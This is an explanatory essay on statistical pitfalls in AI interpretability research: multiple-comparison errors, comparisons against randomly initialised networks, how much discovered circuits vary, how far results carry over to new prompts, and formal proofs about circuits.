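In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using a standard analysis of the time, they found places in the salmon's brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotional situations. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

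A search for important attention heads carries the same risk. Suppose a researcher ablates each of pythia-1b's 128 heads on 25 prompts, and no head has a real average effect on the logit difference. A head's effect still varies from prompt to prompt. If its standard deviation is 0.5, the average over 25 prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√25 = 0.1, and any average beyond ±0.196 counts as significant at the 5% level. About six heads will pass (128 × 0.05 = 6.4), and the largest effect will typically be about 0.28, which will look like a real finding if the researcher reports only that head.

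The simplest correction is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the threshold here to about ±0.36. The researcher can also test the six heads again on new prompts, where effects that arose by chance should mostly disappear.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any case in which a complete analysis yields an explanation of a system known to lack the relevant mechanism. Correcting for the number of tests removes only the easy cases. In the harder ones, the effect is well above chance, but the same method finds an equally large effect in a network with random weights. For example, alignment maps can score highly on untrained networks.

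### Comparing a network with randomised copies

The paper proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. An explanation is a best guess based on a limited sample of a network's behaviour, and another sample might have led to a different one. Interchange intervention accuracy, for instance, depends on a finite set of input pairs and often on a search with a random starting point, yet researchers usually report it without a margin of error.

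To test whether a result reflects what the network has learned, the researcher runs the same method on randomised networks:

1. Choose a score T, such as a probe's accuracy or a circuit's faithfulness.
2. Apply the method to the trained network and record the score, T_obs.
3. Create B networks with the same architecture and random weights.
4. Repeat the whole method on each of them, including any training or search.
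5. Calculate p = (1 + the number of randomised networks with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1).

If 2 of 100 randomised networks match the trained one, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. With 20 randomised networks, p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048.

This limits false alarms for a single claim, but a researcher who tests 128 heads separately must still correct for the number of tests. With the simple correction, p must be at most 0.05/128, or about 0.0004, which takes at least 2,559 randomised networks. The researcher can use far fewer by defining T as the largest effect among all the heads. Each randomised network is then searched as thoroughly as the trained one, and 19 randomised networks are enough to reach p = 0.05.

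*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, with 100 randomised networks in each experiment. Probes on every layer of BERT could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but no layer did significantly better than the randomised networks. When the probes identified parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better. A randomised network can still preserve information about which words a text contains, so a probe can learn that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews even if the network has learned nothing about reviews. BERT may still contain information about sentiment, because its advantage over the randomised networks grew in later layers and a larger experiment might have found that advantage significant.

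The choice of randomised network determines what the comparison can show. In a third experiment, probes read the latitude and longitude of places from pythia-160m. The researchers randomised the layers but kept the trained word embeddings, which alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. The randomised layers lowered this figure to about 38%, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. The comparison therefore isolates what the layers add to the embeddings. For patching experiments, a fully random network may be too weak a baseline, because it can't do the task. A partly trained network, or one with only some layers randomised, would be a harder test.

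A random baseline cannot distinguish between two explanations that both fit the trained network. In the paper's example, units A and B both copy an input X, and either is enough to make the output 1. Circuits with only A, only B, or both fit equally well until a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0. The network then outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0, which rules it out. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A in the same way.

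### Readable features in random transformers

A study of sparse autoencoders shows how much a common measure of success can miss. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of them with random weights. For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features based on texts that activated them. A language model was then given other texts with certain words marked, and judged from the description whether those words had activated the feature.

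In many settings, particularly in the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave each word a new random embedding every time it appeared, so the network could not recognise repeated words. The scores then fell almost to the level of guessing.

Features in the later layers of trained models did respond to a wider variety of words than those in random networks, which mostly responded to one word or a few. "Active on the word *the*" can be an accurate description of a feature in a random network, so a high score is not evidence that the network learned the feature. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores of this kind cannot show which features reflect learning, not that features from trained models are meaningless.

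### How much circuits vary

Even in a trained network, a different sample of prompts can lead to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For example, two 100-connection circuits that share 72 connections have an index of 0.56.

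| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Inputs on which the circuit and model gave different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same prompts at random | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

These figures are unreliable evidence that paraphrasing matters less than resampling, because the rows don't cover the same tasks. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement.

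A method's settings can affect the result even more than the data does. In one task, the instruction-tuned Llama model had to complete a sentence with a later year than one already mentioned. Two settings of the same method produced circuits for this task with 10 and 28 connections. The circuits shared only three connections, yet their outputs differed from the model's on 20% and 19% of inputs. Someone who saw only one circuit would have no reason to suspect that the other existed.

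Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled datasets and reporting the average overlap between the circuits found. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This measure counts every connection equally, so a low value could also come from a circuit with a stable core whose other connections vary between datasets.

Some of the variation comes from the fast approximations researchers use to avoid patching every connection. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was often about half its average. With attribution patching, one of these approximations, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

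*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduces this error with a better approximation. The usual method moves gradually from one input to the other and multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. Suppose an activation rises by 9 in the first half of the move and by 1 in the second, and the output rises by the same amount as the activation in the first half but does not respond to it in the second. The true effect is 9, but the usual method gives 10 × 0.5 = 5. The new method multiplies each part of the change by its own gradient, which gives 9 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 9. With the new method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as before, and often more.

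Better approximations did not remove the differences between sentence patterns. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, the patterns formed two groups with almost no overlap between their circuits. Circuits also depended on the pattern in the names task and the task with years. This seems to conflict with the high overlap for paraphrases in the table. One likely reason is that the table compares circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between individual prompts.

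Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one complete circuit for a task may be impossible, because people can phrase a task in unlimited ways. Low overlap between circuits is weak evidence for this on its own, since two nearly separate circuits can account for the same behaviour equally well. But circuits for prompts with the same pattern were very similar, so random variation can't explain the two groups. In one case, when the researchers patched a circuit that had promoted plural verbs on one prompt, it promoted singular verbs on another.

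Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly solve the problem. Circuits for different patterns overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so the models may simply have reused the same parts for many purposes.

Other variation is less serious than it looks. For one agreement prompt, a measure of the difference between a circuit's effect and the model's was 0.27 for a circuit with 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one. The measure divides this difference by the model's effect, so it becomes very large when the model's effect is close to zero. If the model's effect is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.2.

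### From tested prompts to new ones

An average effect depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose an intervention lowers refusals by 60 percentage points on plain requests but has no effect on requests framed as fiction. If 90% of the test prompts are plain, the average effect in the test is 54 points. If 20% of users' requests are plain, the average effect among users is 12 points.

In general, the average effect is the sum of wₖτₖ over the kinds of prompt, where wₖ is the share of prompts of kind k and τₖ is the effect on them. A researcher who has measured the effect on each kind can predict the average for a new mix of prompts by substituting the new shares. Researchers in causal inference use the term transportability for the question of when a result carries over to another setting, and Joshi and colleagues want interpretability researchers to address it when they state their conclusions.

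The prediction works only if the effect on each kind of prompt stays the same. For an intervention on activations, the direction must represent the same thing in the new prompts, and later layers must use it in the same way. The score must also measure the same behaviour as before. Researchers cannot calculate the effect on a kind of prompt that the experiment left out.

A change of topic can break these conditions. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder trained on pairs of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. An intervention meant to change one might also change the other, as with the direction that could represent honesty or formality.

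Another reason for caution is that the effects of steering can vary widely from one input to the next, as Lee and colleagues note. Some model-editing researchers have checked whether a model still gives a changed fact when the prompt is paraphrased, but according to Wu and colleagues, such checks are not yet standard practice in interpretability.

### Finding where a hypothesis fits

When a proposed algorithm passes only some interchange interventions, the average score doesn't show whether it fails at random or on a particular kind of input. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, sort the inputs to find out:

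1. Keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly.
2. Propose where in the network a variable of the algorithm is represented.
3. Swap that part of the activations between pairs of inputs, and connect two inputs if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

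The researchers first trained GPT-2 small to compute "(p and q) or r", where p, q and r are each true or false. One location seemed to hold the final answer, but swaps there worked only about 78% of the time. The method split the inputs into two groups, one where "p and q" was always true and one where it was always false. In the second group the answer was just r, so a location that held only r could pass for one that held the answer. The researchers therefore added "p and q" to the algorithm as a separate step, and a second round of sorting separated p from q. The result was also evidence against the model computing "(p or r) and (q or r)", which gives the same answer as the original formula on every input.

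However, high accuracy within a group can be uninformative. When "p and q" is true, the final answer is true whatever r is, so swaps in an unused location would also score 100%.

One experiment gave Gemma 2 2B lists of ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer", each followed by a question such as "Who filled a cup?" It tested the hypothesis that the model finds the answer by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions. The hypothesis held mainly when the answer was in one of the first three positions or the last, and failed for the six in between. Other researchers had already found this pattern by hand, so the experiment mainly shows that the method can recover a known failure.

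The method selects inputs on which the hypothesis works, so a high score on those inputs is guaranteed. But a large group is unlikely to arise by chance. If 24% of pairs among 1,000 inputs were connected at random, the largest fully connected group would typically have about eight members. The fourth step is a stronger check. Swaps among new inputs worked 90% of the time when Li and colleagues selected the inputs by position alone, and 98% of the time when they used sparse autoencoder features to select them.

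The last test concerned directions in Llama 3.1 8B that were supposed to hold a city's language but not its country, continent or time zone. Only 14.3% of swaps worked. The method found one group of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones, with about 98% accuracy in each. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the language unchanged, so it would pass even if it did nothing. Li and colleagues rightly conclude that the directions do not represent language in general.

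The method requires the researcher to propose an algorithm and a location, and its developers have so far tested it mostly on hypotheses with a single variable.

### What a proof adds

All of these tests use samples. If a circuit matches the model on all of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, a researcher can be 95% confident that it differs on fewer than 0.3% of prompts from the same source. That could still mean thousands of failures in a million prompts, and the bound doesn't apply to prompts from other sources. A formal proof covers every input in a stated set, including rare ones.

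Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give such guarantees for circuits in standard vision models. They take a set of images and include every possible image within a small distance of one of them. They then prove that

‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every image z in this region,

where f_G(z) is the network's output, f_C(z) is the circuit's output with the rest of the network fixed at constant values, and δ is the largest difference they allow. To do this, they connect the network and a copy of the circuit to the same input. A verification program then tries to show that no input in the region can make the two outputs differ by more than δ.

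They can also prove that a circuit keeps working when the rest of the network takes any values it could have on inputs in the region. An ordinary ablation test checks only the few replacement values that the researcher chose. Circuits from standard methods had much weaker guarantees, and Hadad and colleagues report that even tiny changes to the input could make them disagree with the model.

The number of proofs needed depends on how small the circuit has to be. For a network with 1,000 components, a binary search needs about 10 proofs, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one component it can't lose. Guaranteeing that removing any single component would break the circuit may take about 500,000 proofs. Each proof can also require a lot of computation. Verification programs can give exact answers for networks built from piecewise-linear functions, but they usually use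 approximate bounds to save time, so they may fail to certify a circuit that does meet the condition.

Proving that a circuit matches a network on every input doesn't show that it is the only circuit that does. In a small network that Hadad and colleagues describe, one component computes the output directly, while two others produce the same output when combined. Each circuit matches the network on every input, and neither contains a smaller circuit that does.

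The exact methods do not apply directly to language models, because the softmax in their attention heads is not piecewise linear. The stated set of inputs is also harder to choose. A small region around an image contains slightly altered versions of it, but a small region around a prompt's embeddings consists mostly of points that match no text. A paraphrase would usually lie outside the region, because it uses different words and often a different number of tokens. A proof about that region would therefore not establish whether the circuit still matches the model when someone rewords the prompt.
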